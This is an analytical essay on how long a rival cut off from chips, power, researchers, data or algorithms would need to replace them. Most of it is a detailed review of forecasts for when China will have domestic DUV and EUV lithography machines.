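# How long a rival would need to replace each input to frontier AI, and what that says about lasting control

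## What replacement time is and how to state the question

Companies build frontier AI models, the most capable of their day, from a few inputs. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, lists advanced processors, large datasets, specialised labour, electricity and access to cloud infrastructure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists compute (the computing capacity that trains and runs models), algorithmic techniques and data. Together, these lists reduce to five inputs: chips, electric power, researchers, data and algorithms (the methods for designing and training a model).

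Some of these inputs have very few suppliers. The Dutch firm ASML is the only commercial maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips, according to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. A government with authority over such a supplier can stop it from selling to a rival. Export rules bar ASML from shipping EUV machines to China, and in 2024 China banned gallium exports to the United States. Such a ban hurts the rival until it gets the input some other way. Replacement time is how long a cut-off rival needs to regain enough of an input, at a stated quality, volume and cost, by its fastest route.

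A common ranking gives about a decade for replacing leading-edge chipmaking, years for electric power, years for researchers and months for algorithms. The chipmaking estimate has rough support. An EUV lithography machine has more than 100,000 components, and its maker, ASML, draws on 5,100 suppliers, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. But these categories are broad, and "chipmaking" alone includes machines whose estimated replacement times differ by at least five years. TrendForce (2026) reported the bank UBS's view that China could produce immersion DUV machines, the older type of advanced lithography, in volume within two to five years, but that Chinese EUV is unlikely within a decade.

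### Where the measure comes from

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman gave three reasons a country can find it hard to stop trading with a particular partner: the country's net gain from the trade, "the length and the painfulness" of the adjustment if the partner breaks it off, and the strength of the domestic groups that have come to depend on the trade. Replacement time measures the length of that adjustment.

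Replacement time can mislead on its own, because the other factors on his list also matter. A rival that gained little from an input may go without it for ten years with little harm. Baldwin (1980), in *Interdependence and power*, argues that writers on world politics have usually used "dependence" to mean what a party would lose by breaking a relationship. He cites a seventeenth-century English remark about relying on foreign countries for hemp as an early example. He also cautions that a country that grows richer through trade comes to depend on trade, but not necessarily on any one product or partner. It may be able to buy the same product from another country.

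Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye explicitly considered time in the first chapter of *Power and Interdependence* (1977). They defined sensitivity as the cost that an outside event imposes on a country before the country changes its policies, and vulnerability as the cost that remains afterward. Kenneth Waltz had drawn the same distinction in 1970, as Baldwin points out. Keohane and Nye argued that a large import share shows little about vulnerability until one knows what substitutes would cost "in time as well as money".

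Medical masks in 2020 show how high sensitivity can coexist with low vulnerability. Fishman (2026) recalls in *How to Fight an Economic War* that the United States bought roughly three-quarters of its masks from China, while American producers covered less than a tenth of demand. When Beijing curbed exports, shelves emptied. By the summer, masks were plentiful enough for state and local governments to require them, and within a year of the outbreak American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. Import share alone would have made masks look like a more serious economic weapon than they were.

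Fishman, who is at the Council on Foreign Relations, uses the case to explain the second part of a three-part test for a chokepoint. First, one country or a group of close allies must hold a dominant share of the market, which he finds in practice means close to 90 percent. Second, substitutes must be unavailable in the short term. Third, the controlling side must be able to do great harm while suffering little itself. American tariffs on Canada fail the third part. Canada sends more than 75 percent of its exports to the United States and cannot quickly sell them elsewhere, but American refineries and power grids need Canadian supply, and Washington ended up exempting most of the goods. Chinese rare earths pass the test. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare-earth elements and magnets in 2024, while Fishman cites a US Geological Survey estimate that losing 30 percent of its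 neodymium supply alone would cost the United States more than $600 billion.

The weakness of this test is that "short term" has no figure. Fishman says a rare-earth mine typically takes nine years to reach production, but he also quotes the US Treasury Secretary's hope of breaking China's hold in two. He reasonably considers even two years a long time to stay exposed, but a government deciding whether to give in to a threat would want to know whether it faces two years or nine.

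People often use market share as a stand-in for replacement time, perhaps because it is much easier to measure. Akimitsu scores each layer of the AI supply chain on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal suppliers score 1,000. EUV lithography scores 10,000, gallium 9,804, the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory 8,100, and the use of frontier models about 1,150. These scores are a poor guide to replacement time. Gallium scores almost as high as EUV, but Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina and recover almost none of the gallium dissolved in it, which they could do by adding equipment to existing plants. Electric power has no dominant supplier, yet a new American generator waits about five years for a grid connection.

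### Fixing the terms

Suppose someone says that China is ten years from replacing Western chipmaking tools. Nobody could check that claim unless the speaker also specified which tools, how many, and when the ten years start.

The question should first specify who is cutting off whom. The controller is often a coalition. For example, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make all the world's high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to an AI processor. A ban therefore needs both governments, and it fails if South Korea drops out. It also matters whether the rival is a firm or a state. Akimitsu finds that the production of frontier models is very dispersed by firm, with a concentration index near 500, but highly concentrated by country, at about 5,539, because nearly all the producers are American or Chinese. A start-up looking for a model therefore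 has plenty of sellers, while a country on bad terms with both Washington and Beijing has very few.

Replacement time also depends on what counts as replaced. The required quality makes the largest difference, and it needs a fixed reference point. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a developer in 2026 could spend less than $10 million to reproduce a model that had cost tens of millions to train three years earlier, while estimates for training a 2026 frontier model run to hundreds of millions. A rival with $10 million can therefore match the 2023 standard, so its catch-up time is zero by that measure. It is nowhere near the current standard and may never reach it.

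For the same reason, a lag measures how far behind a rival is, not how long it would need to catch up. The Substrate's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* puts Chinese logic chips, which do the computing, three to five years behind those of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. China can therefore make roughly what TSMC made three to five years ago, but catching up may take longer than that because TSMC keeps improving and the next step may be harder than the last. In lithography, a similar mistake is to treat a prototype as a machine that a factory can use every day.

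Some routes that look fast cannot supply enough volume. Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, cites a median estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024. Smuggling takes weeks or months, which makes it the fastest route, but those chips came to only 6 to 10 percent of China's AI computing capacity. Smuggling may meet the need at once if a military laboratory wants a few thousand chips, but it only reduces the shortage if the goal is to supply a national AI industry.

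For materials at least, a higher price usually matters less than one might expect, because it raises the cost of the finished product only in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If an input makes up 1 percent of the cost of a chip and its price triples, the chip costs about 2 percent more. Akimitsu concludes that the danger with minerals such as gallium is losing the supply altogether, and a rival cut off from them can accept a very expensive substitute. Price matters more for lithography machines. An immersion DUV machine costs nearly $90 million and an advanced EUV machine more than $200 million, according to TrendForce's report, so a domestic version at five times the price would strain a chipmaker's finances.

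Replacement time is measured from the cut-off, when the rival can no longer lawfully obtain the input from its usual supplier. China has already been cut off from EUV machines, but not from ASML's products as a whole. It still accounted for 14 percent of the company's system sales in the second quarter of 2026, down from 19 percent in the first. An estimate of ten years for EUV and an estimate of five for DUV may therefore start from different dates, and the DUV period may not have started yet.

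The next step is to list the ways a rival could replace the input. It could rebuild the supplier's product at home, buy elsewhere, smuggle, rent, copy, hire the people who know how, or do without. For minerals, Akimitsu considers seven options: mining, refining, recovering a by-product, manufacturing a synthetic version, substituting, recycling and finding a friendlier seller. Each route should be checked for dependence on the same controller. China dominates natural graphite, for example, but it also makes 91 to 94 percent of battery-grade synthetic graphite, so switching to the synthetic kind would leave a rival largely dependent on China.

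Doing without the input is the route that estimates most often leave out. How well this works depends on complementarity, the degree to which one input is useless without another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this as the deciding factor in whether a shortage of compute, data or human labour holds up AI progress. A rival short of chips can partly compensate if better algorithms can substitute for them, but not if chips and algorithms are useful only in fixed proportions.

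A usable question might be, "If the Dutch government ended all sales of immersion DUV machines to China on 1 January 2027, how long would it be before Chinese chipmakers could get 50 new machines a year, from any source, that are as precise and reliable as ASML's and cost no more than twice as much?"

### The arithmetic

Every route consists of links: the parts, permits, buildings and skills that the rival must have before the input flows again. If work on the links can go on side by side, the route takes as long as its slowest link. Testing comes on top of that, and so does ramp-up, the climb from a first working unit to the required volume. Replacement time is the total for the quickest route:

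$T = \min_r \left( \max_j d_{rj} + q_r \right)$

Here $d_{rj}$ is the time that link $j$ takes on route $r$, and $q_r$ is the time for testing and ramp-up on that route. Links that cannot overlap count as one link, with their times added together. For example, if operators can start training only after the plant is built, the link's time is the construction time plus the training time.

Electricity shows why the slowest step deserves most of the attention. Marciniak notes that companies can sometimes plan or contract a large power plant faster than a high-voltage line, which needs permits, land and lengthy construction. In those cases, building plants faster would not get power to a data centre any sooner.

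Two things shorten the wait that a rival actually feels. The head start, $H$, is the part of the rebuilding work already done when the cut-off comes. The buffer, $B$, is the time that the rival can carry on with the stocks and equipment it holds. What is left is the shortage window:

$W = T - H - B$

If the result is negative, there is no shortage.

Rivals often start building replacements long before anyone cuts them off. China launched its own system for clearing payments in renminbi a year after the United States imposed financial sanctions on Russia in 2014. As Fishman describes it, the aim is a parallel system that China could scale up quickly in a crisis, and about 1,700 institutions now take part.

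Buffers differ a great deal between firms and uses. Camba reports that the carmakers Hyundai and Kia hold about a year of rare-earth and magnet inventory, and that American government stockpiles would sustain selected defence manufacturing for several months. These figures assume steady use, but demand in AI grows quickly. Akimitsu cites training compute doubling roughly every six months over the deep-learning era. If use of an input doubled that fast, a stock that would last a year at today's rate would run out in about seven and a half months.

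As a hypothetical example, an input takes 12 years to replace. Its three main parts are developed in parallel and take nine, seven and five years, then testing and ramp-up take three more. The rival began work on all three parts four years before the cut-off on 1 January 2027 and holds one year of stock. The stock runs out at the end of 2027 and the replacement is ready at the start of 2035, so the rival is short of the input for seven years. Hiring more people for the five-year part would not make the replacement ready sooner. Taking two years off the nine-year part would make it ready two years sooner, but saving a third year there would not help, because the seven-year part would then take the longest.

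Other changes to the example matter more than any such speed-up. Suppose a firm in a third country could supply the whole volume five years after the cut-off. Or suppose the rival would accept an older version of the product, which takes six years of work in total, and the four years already done count in full towards it.

| Case | Work on the fastest route | Already done | Stock | Shortage window |
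|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild at home | 12 years | 4 years | 1 year | 7 years |
| Rebuild at home, larger stock | 12 years | 4 years | 3 years | 5 years |
| Supplier in a third country | 5 years | 0 | 1 year | 4 years |
| Older version is good enough | 6 years | 4 years | 1 year | 1 year |

Two analysts could therefore report seven years and one year for the same country and the same input, and disagree only about whether the older version is good enough. There is a separate dispute about whether even seven years is long enough to matter politically, and the answer depends partly on how soon decisive AI arrives. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US export controls on AI and semiconductors* contrasts arrival in two or three years with arrival in a decade or more.

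A forecast that counts from today already excludes the work done so far, so subtracting the head start again makes the window too short. A head start also applies to only one route, since years spent building machines at home don't speed up a foreign supplier. If the rival in the example had finished eight of the 12 years on the home route, it would need only four more, which is less than the foreign supplier's five. The safe order is to subtract the head start on each route first and then pick the route with the least time left.

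The window also treats replacement as a switch that flips on one day, and in practice supply tends to come back in pieces. If $s_t$ is the share of its needs that the rival can meet in year $t$, and $c_t$ is what a whole year without the input would cost it, the total damage is

$C = \sum_t c_t \, (1 - s_t)$

A rival might meet none of its needs in the first two years of the seven-year window, 30 percent in the next two, 60 percent in the two after that and 90 percent in the last. The missing supply would then add up to 4.3 years' worth instead of seven. The damage is probably smaller still, because a sensible government gives the first units to the uses it values most.

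Demand also adjusts by degrees. Akimitsu notes that manufacturers now use nearly 30 percent less rare-earth material per unit than in 2010, mostly by economizing within the same technology. Switching materials outright is rarer. Copper has cost more than three and a half times as much as aluminium for most of the past five years, yet industry has not made the switch that many people expected at a ratio of three. A curve of falling costs therefore describes most shortages better than a fixed period that ends abruptly, and a threat has most of its force in the steep early part of that curve.

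### Whether anyone can withhold the input

A long replacement time gives a controller leverage over a rival only if the controller can keep the input from the rival. The ranking of replacement times (a decade, years, years and months) is easily mistaken for a ranking of leverage.

Power is the clearest example. No foreign government imposes the five-year wait for a grid connection in the United States. Akimitsu attributes it to physics and the pace of approval. So the time needed to add power mostly reflects how fast a country can build at home. A foreign supplier could still withhold some of what goes into the grid, such as the refined graphite in large batteries or the rare-earth magnets in some wind turbines, but each of those is a separate input with its own replacement time.

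Researchers take years to train, but they can resign and take their know-how to a job abroad. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares inputs on properties like these. It rates compute high for detectability (how easily an outsider can notice that someone has it) and for the concentration of its supply chain. Talent rates medium on both, data rates low on both, and algorithms rate low for detectability and medium for concentration. Of the four, only compute has few suppliers and consists of goods that an inspector can find and count.

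Even physical goods can be hard to control. *Economic Warfare and Military Power*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, advises governments to look for inputs that an adversary cannot replace "within the required time horizon", which is close to the idea of replacement time. It then warns that a government can identify such an input and still fail to control it. If traders can relabel a shipment, send it through a third country or mix it with lawful supply, the rival can keep buying the input and doesn't need to spend years replacing it. The paper notes that American rules against Chinese rare earths rely on declarations by contractors, who often cannot verify what suppliers three steps down the chain are doing.

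Control over one input also does not automatically give control over another. Laboratories use chips to test new ideas, so a chip ban could lengthen the time a rival needs to find new algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) tested this by working out how many of a set of known techniques developers could still have found under various limits on computing. Limits began to matter only at levels 10 to 100 times below what companies used to train frontier models in 2025, and the paper concludes that American export controls on AI hardware are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states. However, the method counts which discoveries would have remained possible and is less informative about how quickly developers would have made them. A laboratory with a tenth of the chips may reach the same ideas later.

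## Estimating the time to replace lithography machines

A lithography machine prints circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer by projecting light from a patterned plate, called a mask. The wafer is coated with photoresist, a chemical that reacts where the light strikes. Other tools then etch the pattern into the wafer, and the factory repeats the cycle for each layer of the chip. The machine's precision and speed largely determine how many working chips a factory produces and whether it earns back its investment (TrendForce, 2025).

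Chipmakers label each generation of chips with a length in nanometres (nm), and smaller numbers mean finer patterns. An immersion DUV machine, which shines its light through a layer of water, can print the patterns for 28 nm chips in one exposure. The same machine can make 7 nm chips if the factory exposes the same layer several times with offset patterns, a technique called multipatterning. TSMC began producing 7 nm chips this way in 2018. The extra steps raise costs and ruin more chips, and leading chipmakers turned to EUV for the generations that followed. China can therefore make AI chips without EUV, and could make more of them with more immersion machines, but it needs EUV to make better ones in large volumes.

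EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, which the machine's lasers cannot emit directly. heise's *EUV Lithography* explains that ASML's machines instead send 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second into a chamber and hit each droplet twice with a laser, first to flatten it and then to heat it into a plasma that emits EUV light. Splattering tin dirtied the chamber and helped keep the technology out of factories for years. Mirrors carry the light to the wafer, but each one absorbs some of it, so only a fraction of the energy arrives.

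The German firm Zeiss supplies the mirrors, which take months to make, and Trumpf, also German, supplies the lasers. A rival cannot order the same parts because ASML's contracts forbid its core suppliers to sell EUV components to anyone else. ASML also owns 24.9 percent of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the optics.

A rival also can't easily get a whole machine. ASML's most advanced systems weigh 180 tons, and the company tracks where each one is. 凤凰网's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites company documents that list 314 EUV machines in operation and 26 retired, with none in mainland China. China must therefore either rebuild EUV at home or get by with DUV.

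### The arithmetic of the 2026 forecast

ASML took more than two decades to bring EUV to market. An industry consortium began commercial development in 1997, and ASML joined it in 1999. The company had a working prototype in 2001, shipped demonstration tools between 2006 and 2008, completed a full prototype machine in 2010 and began shipping a model for volume production in 2017. Samsung and TSMC started commercial production with it in 2019, and TSMC used it for 5 nm chips in 2020.

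The AI Futures Project and The Substrate used this record in June 2026 to estimate when China will catch up. Their two milestones are large-scale commercial use of a domestic immersion DUV machine that can make 7 nm chips and of a domestic EUV machine that can make 5 nm chips. A prototype that prints a few chips would not meet either milestone.

They then applied two methods. The industry-level method takes the time the world industry needed to develop a technology and adds it to the year China began. The product-level method finds the old ASML machine that most resembles China's current one and assumes China will need as long as ASML did from there:

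$F = t + (g - m)$

Here $F$ is the forecast year, $t$ is the year China had its machine, $m$ is the year ASML had a comparable one, and $g$ is the year ASML or its customers reached the goal.

| Goal | Method | Time taken in the past | Added to | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm DUV | Industry | 30 years, from the first DUV research tool (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm chips (2018) | Founding of the Chinese toolmaker SMEE, 2002 | 2032 |
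| 7 nm DUV | Industry | 27 years, from ASML's first commercial DUV tool (1991) to 2018 | SMEE's first tool of that type, 2011 | 2038 |
| 7 nm DUV | Product | 8 years, from ASML's 2007 machines to its first 7 nm-capable model (2015) | Chinese 28 nm prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
| 7 nm DUV | Product | 11 years, from 2007 to TSMC's 7 nm chips (2018) | Chinese 28 nm prototype, 2025 | 2036 |
| 5 nm EUV | Industry | 23 years, from the consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm chips (2020) | "Made in China 2025" plan, 2015 | 2038 |
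| 5 nm EUV | Industry | 23 years, as above | Start of serious commercial efforts, 2021 | 2044 |
| 5 nm EUV | Product | 12 years, from ASML's 2008 demonstration tools to 2020 | Chinese EUV prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
| 5 nm EUV | Product | 14 years, from ASML's 2006 demonstration tools to 2020 | Chinese EUV prototype, 2025 | 2039 |

Together, the two methods give a range of 2032 to 2038 for DUV and 2037 to 2044 for EUV. The AI Futures Project treats the midpoint of each method's range as its median. For DUV, both medians are about 2035. For EUV, the median is 2041 by the industry-level method and 2038 by the product-level method.

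The industry-level method is the weaker of the two for DUV. It counts all the years since 1988, but nobody was trying to make 7 nm chips in the 1990s, so it may overstate the time needed by a latecomer that wants 7 nm from the outset. The 2032 date may also be too early, because the two starting points are not closely comparable. SMEE was a new company in 2002, while Nikon had already delivered a DUV tool for research by 1988. For DUV, the product-level range of 2033 to 2036 is probably the better starting estimate.

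That range depends on which ASML machine the Chinese EUV prototype most resembles, and each year of error in the match moves the forecast by a year. If the closest match is ASML's first working prototype of 2001, China would reach 5 nm in 2044, because ASML's customers took another 19 years to get there. If it is ASML's full prototype of 2010, the date is 2035. The AI Futures Project rules out the 2010 match because the Chinese machine relies mainly on foreign parts. This seems right, but it is a judgement about a secret machine that few outsiders have seen.

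### When the clock starts

Replacement time is counted from the cut-off, which for EUV was 2019, when the Dutch government, under American pressure, blocked the sale of a machine to China. If China replaces EUV between 2037 and 2044, the replacement time is 18 to 25 years. That is how long the ban would have to last before China recovers from it. A government deciding now how much longer the ban will work needs the time remaining from 2026, which is 11 to 18 years.

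The common estimate of "about a decade" for leading-edge chipmaking matches only the shortest estimates of the time remaining. It may come from statements that China will not have EUV within a decade, which give a minimum rather than an expected date.

China can still buy some immersion DUV models, so the replacement period for these machines has barely begun. If the Dutch government ended all sales on 1 January 2027, the forecast range would imply a replacement time of roughly five to eleven years for machines that can make 7 nm chips. China would start with a large fleet, having imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. As long as those kept running, the ban would mainly limit expansion.

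### Rival estimates

Other forecasts range from 2028 to beyond 2036, although many of them describe different events.

| Who | What has to exist | When |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing's goal, as Reuters reported it | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2028, or 2030 according to people close to the project |
| SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | Pre-commercial EUV machines | By 2030 |
| Ahn Jin-ho, April 2026 | EUV machines fit for high-volume manufacturing | Unlikely within a decade |
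| UBS, September 2026 | A viable alternative to ASML's EUV machines | Unlikely within a decade |
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | EUV in large-scale commercial use at 5 nm | 2037 to 2044 |
| SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | Fully domestic DUV machines | By 2030 |
| UBS, September 2026 | High-volume production of immersion DUV | Two to five years |
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | Immersion DUV in large-scale commercial use at 7 nm | 2032 to 2038 |

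UBS's analysts studied Chinese patents on light sources and lasers and concluded that China is about where ASML was in 2004, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. ASML shipped its first immersion machine that year, was selling immersion machines in the 28 nm class or somewhat better two to five years later, and released its first 7 nm-capable model in 2015. The seemingly conflicting DUV forecasts could therefore both be right. China could produce immersion machines in volume by 2031, as UBS expects, and still need until the mid-2030s to reach 7 nm, as the AI Futures Project expects.

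The two estimates nearly agree on EUV. Putting UBS's 2004 match into the product-level formula, with 2026 as the starting year, yields a forecast of 2042, which is more precise than any date UBS itself gives. Patents are also an indirect measure, because they show what engineers are working on but little about whether a machine can run all year.

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expects China to have "pre-commercial" EUV tools by 2030. The AI Futures Project points out that this description would have fitted ASML's machines from 2006 until 2019, so China could meet the forecast and still be years from commercial EUV. SemiAnalysis's DUV forecast is harder to reconcile with the others. If "fully domestic" includes the ability to make 7 nm chips in quantity, the firm expects China to progress considerably faster than ASML did.

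Reports also differ on Beijing's goal for 2028. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), citing two people with knowledge of the project, describes a target of working chips from the prototype by 2028. The Star's *China’s EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) describes an ambition to begin mass production by that year. Only mass production by then would contradict the longer forecasts. In The Star's article, Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks a one-off demonstration is possible but doubts that China will have a machine for high-volume manufacturing within ten years.

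ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in November 2026 that the lack of EUV leaves China's advanced chip technology 10 to 15 years behind (凤凰网, *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远*, 2026). Rahmoune's *Machine EUV* (2026) reports that a manager at Zeiss put the EUV gap at about 15 years. These figures measure how far behind China is, and catching up could take more or less time than that. ASML's chief executive also said 10 to 15 years in 2024, which would mean that China has not narrowed the gap since.

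Fouquet also has a commercial interest. He argues that ASML should keep selling China machines that are more than a decade behind the frontier, because a complete ban would push Chinese firms to build their own. That argument is stronger if the gap is wide and stable. Still, analysts who don't sell these machines also think China is at least a decade from EUV.

Even if forecasters all used the same definition of "replaced", they would still disagree about how advanced China's machines are today and how much faster a follower can go than a pioneer. Evidence can settle the first question fairly soon.

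### New evidence from 2025 and 2026

Reuters revealed the EUV prototype in December 2025. A team that included former ASML engineers had completed it early that year in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen. It takes up nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had not made a working chip by the time of the report. Its main weakness is its optics, because the researchers have struggled to obtain mirrors comparable to Zeiss's.

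The AI Futures Project's product-level forecast already starts from this prototype, so taking more years off it because the prototype exists would count the same evidence twice. Many people treated the prototype as a reason to shorten their own forecasts, which was right for anyone who had assumed that China was still at the research stage.

In July 2026, after the forecast, news came that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, had begun making immersion DUV machines and planned about five for 2026 and 20 for 2027. It had absorbed teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng, the Huawei-linked firm behind the 28 nm prototype. Reports differ on its progress. A Reuters report in The Straits Times on 29 July, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), said that chipmakers would receive the machines later in the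 year and that the design needed more testing. A day later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) said that Aishengna had delivered the first five.

The month-old forecast was for 7 nm production at commercial scale, and it had already mentioned a report that Yuliangsheng was aiming for mass production as early as 2027. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), on the trade site ChinaTechNews, nevertheless presented the news as an embarrassment for the forecast. The forecast was that the 2027 machine would resemble an ASML model from 2009. If Aishengna had such a machine in 2026, China is about a year ahead of schedule, and the product-level range moves from 2033–2036 to 2032–2035.

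Even that one-year shift assumes that the machines perform well in a factory. JP Morgan's analysts warned that high-volume manufacturing depends on yield, speed, reliability over thousands of wafers, and overlay, which is how accurately each layer lines up with the one below. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told the *South China Morning Post* that it is very hard to build immersion machines that run around the clock for a year (Liu, 2026, *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say*). Twenty domestic machines in 2027 would also replace less than half of China's annual DUV imports, which averaged about 45 machines from 2021 to 2024.

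In October 2026 a start-up called Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source in Shanghai and said that 90 percent of the components were made in China. Its product page lists an output above 15 watts, a 1,000-watt laser and more than 100 hours of continuous operation (EconoTimes, *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai*, 2026). ASML was already using 250-watt sources in 2018, and its strongest industrial source today produces 600 watts (van Gerven, *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*, 2026). ASML has shown 1,000 watts in research and plans to have that ready for production by 2030.

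A machine with a 15-watt source would need about 40 times as long as one with a 600-watt source to give each wafer the same amount of light. ASML's lasers reach up to 40 kilowatts, also 40 times the power of Langdao's, so both companies seem to turn a similar share of laser power into EUV light. That share is roughly 1.5 percent, although they may not measure output at the same point. If the shares are similar, Langdao has the basic process working but still has to scale it up without contaminating the optics or losing stability. A hundred hours is about four days, while a chip factory would want the source to run for most of the year.

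Langdao's exhibition staff said mass production of the light source was three to five years away. Even if they are right, the source would arrive between 2029 and 2031, and engineers would then have to fit it into a complete machine and test it with a chipmaker. It also wouldn't speed up work on the mirrors. The October news therefore makes a very late EUV date somewhat less likely, but gives little reason to move the middle of the forecast.

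Ahn suspects that China publicizes such prototypes partly to persuade Washington that export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, points to pressure on state-funded projects to show results (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). Ahn also recalls an earlier Chinese DUV machine that made headlines, but he has not yet heard of anyone using it in mass production.

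### Forecasting from one company

The forecast is based entirely on ASML's history. ASML has 98.7 percent of the immersion DUV market and all of the EUV market, so there is little else to compare China with. The ranges come from choosing different start and end dates within that history. They do not show how much the time would vary between companies attempting the same thing, so the true uncertainty is almost certainly wider than 2037 to 2044.

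ASML is also the company that succeeded. It took more than two decades to turn EUV into a business, and Canon and Nikon never did, despite their long experience in lithography. An average time that included those two failures would not be finite. This counts against the usual argument that a follower must be faster, because some followers, and even some pioneers, never succeed.

China's own record is another check on these estimates. In 2002 the government contracted SMEE to lead work on a dry DUV machine, the type that came before immersion, under a state research programme. SMEE fell well short, and the government renewed the effort in 2008. SMEE had a 90 nm prototype in 2011 but has not sold the machine commercially since. A forecast made in 2011 that assumed China would move as fast as ASML had would have been far too optimistic. But Chinese chipmakers could buy better machines from abroad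 at the time, and SMEE did not have the resources that Beijing and Huawei have committed since.

### What could shorten the time

China already knows that EUV works and broadly how it works. ASML tried liquid xenon as the fuel for its light source before switching to tin, and Chinese engineers can skip that step. Decades of published research cover the rest of the basic approach. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that China could no doubt develop EUV and that only the timing was uncertain.

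Much of the practical knowledge needed to make the machine work is missing from published research, so China has hired people who have it. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank, seven industry experts rated skilled staff as the most important input China lacked for chipmaking equipment, about as important as investment, blueprints and access to existing machines combined. People close to the Shenzhen project told Reuters that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans.

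The recruitment drive for semiconductor experts abroad began in 2019 and offered signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. It targeted recently retired, Chinese-born engineers, who know a great deal and face fewer professional constraints. One recruit received an identity card in a false name and found former colleagues inside who were also using aliases. Lin Nan, once ASML's head of light source technology, now leads a team in Shanghai that filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

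ASML can do little to stop this. European privacy law limits how closely it can track former staff, and confidentiality agreements are hard to enforce in China. In 2019 ASML won $845 million from a former engineer whom it accused of stealing trade secrets. The engineer declared bankruptcy and still works in Beijing with government support, according to court documents.

Engineers have changed a company's prospects before. Liang Mong Song left TSMC and Samsung and later ran SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, which became a global competitor with the help of the engineers who came with him. But making chips on bought machines is a different task from building the machines. ASML also limits each employee's access to EUV information, so a recruit may know one subsystem well but little about how the next one works.

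Salvaged parts also helped the Shenzhen team, which took components from old ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediary companies that hid the buyer. The team used export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon as well. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them while a camera above each desk records the work. Such parts can supply a laboratory but not a production line. They are useful because they let engineers study the complete machine while domestic suppliers are still learning to make the parts.

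The prototype already reflects much of the time saved through recruits and salvage, so subtracting all of it again from the product-level forecast would make the forecast too short. The forecast should be shortened only for any faster progress from here on.

State money matters most where private firms would hesitate to invest. ASML's suppliers had to justify developing EUV parts without knowing whether the machines would ever sell. Chinese suppliers know that the government wants the product. The third phase of the Big Fund, the main state investment vehicle for chips, has $48 billion to invest, and lithography is one of its stated targets. Demand is also stronger, since Chinese chipmakers might want more than 100 EUV machines a year, whereas ASML's early customers bought tens.

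AI could make a larger difference than any of these, but its effect is the hardest to estimate. An EUV machine runs on millions of lines of code, and coding agents can already help write code like this. The AI Futures Project expects better simulation to replace some physical experiments and automated laboratories to run the rest faster. But engineers still have to polish mirrors, test materials and run machines long enough to learn how they fail.

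The physical work limits how much time AI can save. Suppose that ten years of work remain in 2027, with five years of design and software followed by five years of physical work. If AI made the design and software work four times as fast, the total would fall to six and a quarter years, and China would finish in 2033 instead of 2037. Even if AI reduced that work to nothing, the physical work would still take five years. If the two halves ran in parallel, faster design would not finish the project sooner unless AI also sped up the physical work. Anyone who forecasts that China will have EUV before about 2033 therefore needs a reason to think that the physical work will go much faster than it did at ASML.

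### What could lengthen it

ASML built EUV with suppliers that already led the world. Many of China's suppliers come from university and state research projects and have little experience of commercial production. One weak part can delay the whole machine or leave it dependent on imports. In photoresist, for example, Chinese producers have less than 1 percent of the market for the type used in advanced DUV machines, according to James (2026) in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. They have barely begun research on EUV resist. A Chinese EUV machine that needed Japanese resist would leave China exposed to another supply cut-off.

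The other obstacle is that toolmakers need chipmakers to test their machines, because only a working factory produces the thousands of wafers that reveal small faults. A TSMC director in charge of EUV described ASML and TSMC as "one team", and TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in ASML to keep EUV development going. Chinese chipmakers have been much less willing to test domestic machines. A Chinese executive told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that no manufacturer had dared to run a domestic lithography machine in its factory. ASML's machines yield more good chips per hour, so a factory that can get one gives up revenue if it tests a domestic machine instead to help its supplier learn.

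Export controls have begun to change that calculation, and Chinese chipmakers already buy more domestic tools for etching and cleaning. Government orders could push them further. But SMIC is far smaller than TSMC and has less experience with the most advanced generations, so its engineers may find it harder to tell whether a bad wafer comes from the lithography machine or from another step. Controls on other advanced tools could also leave China without a production line good enough to test an EUV machine at 5 nm.

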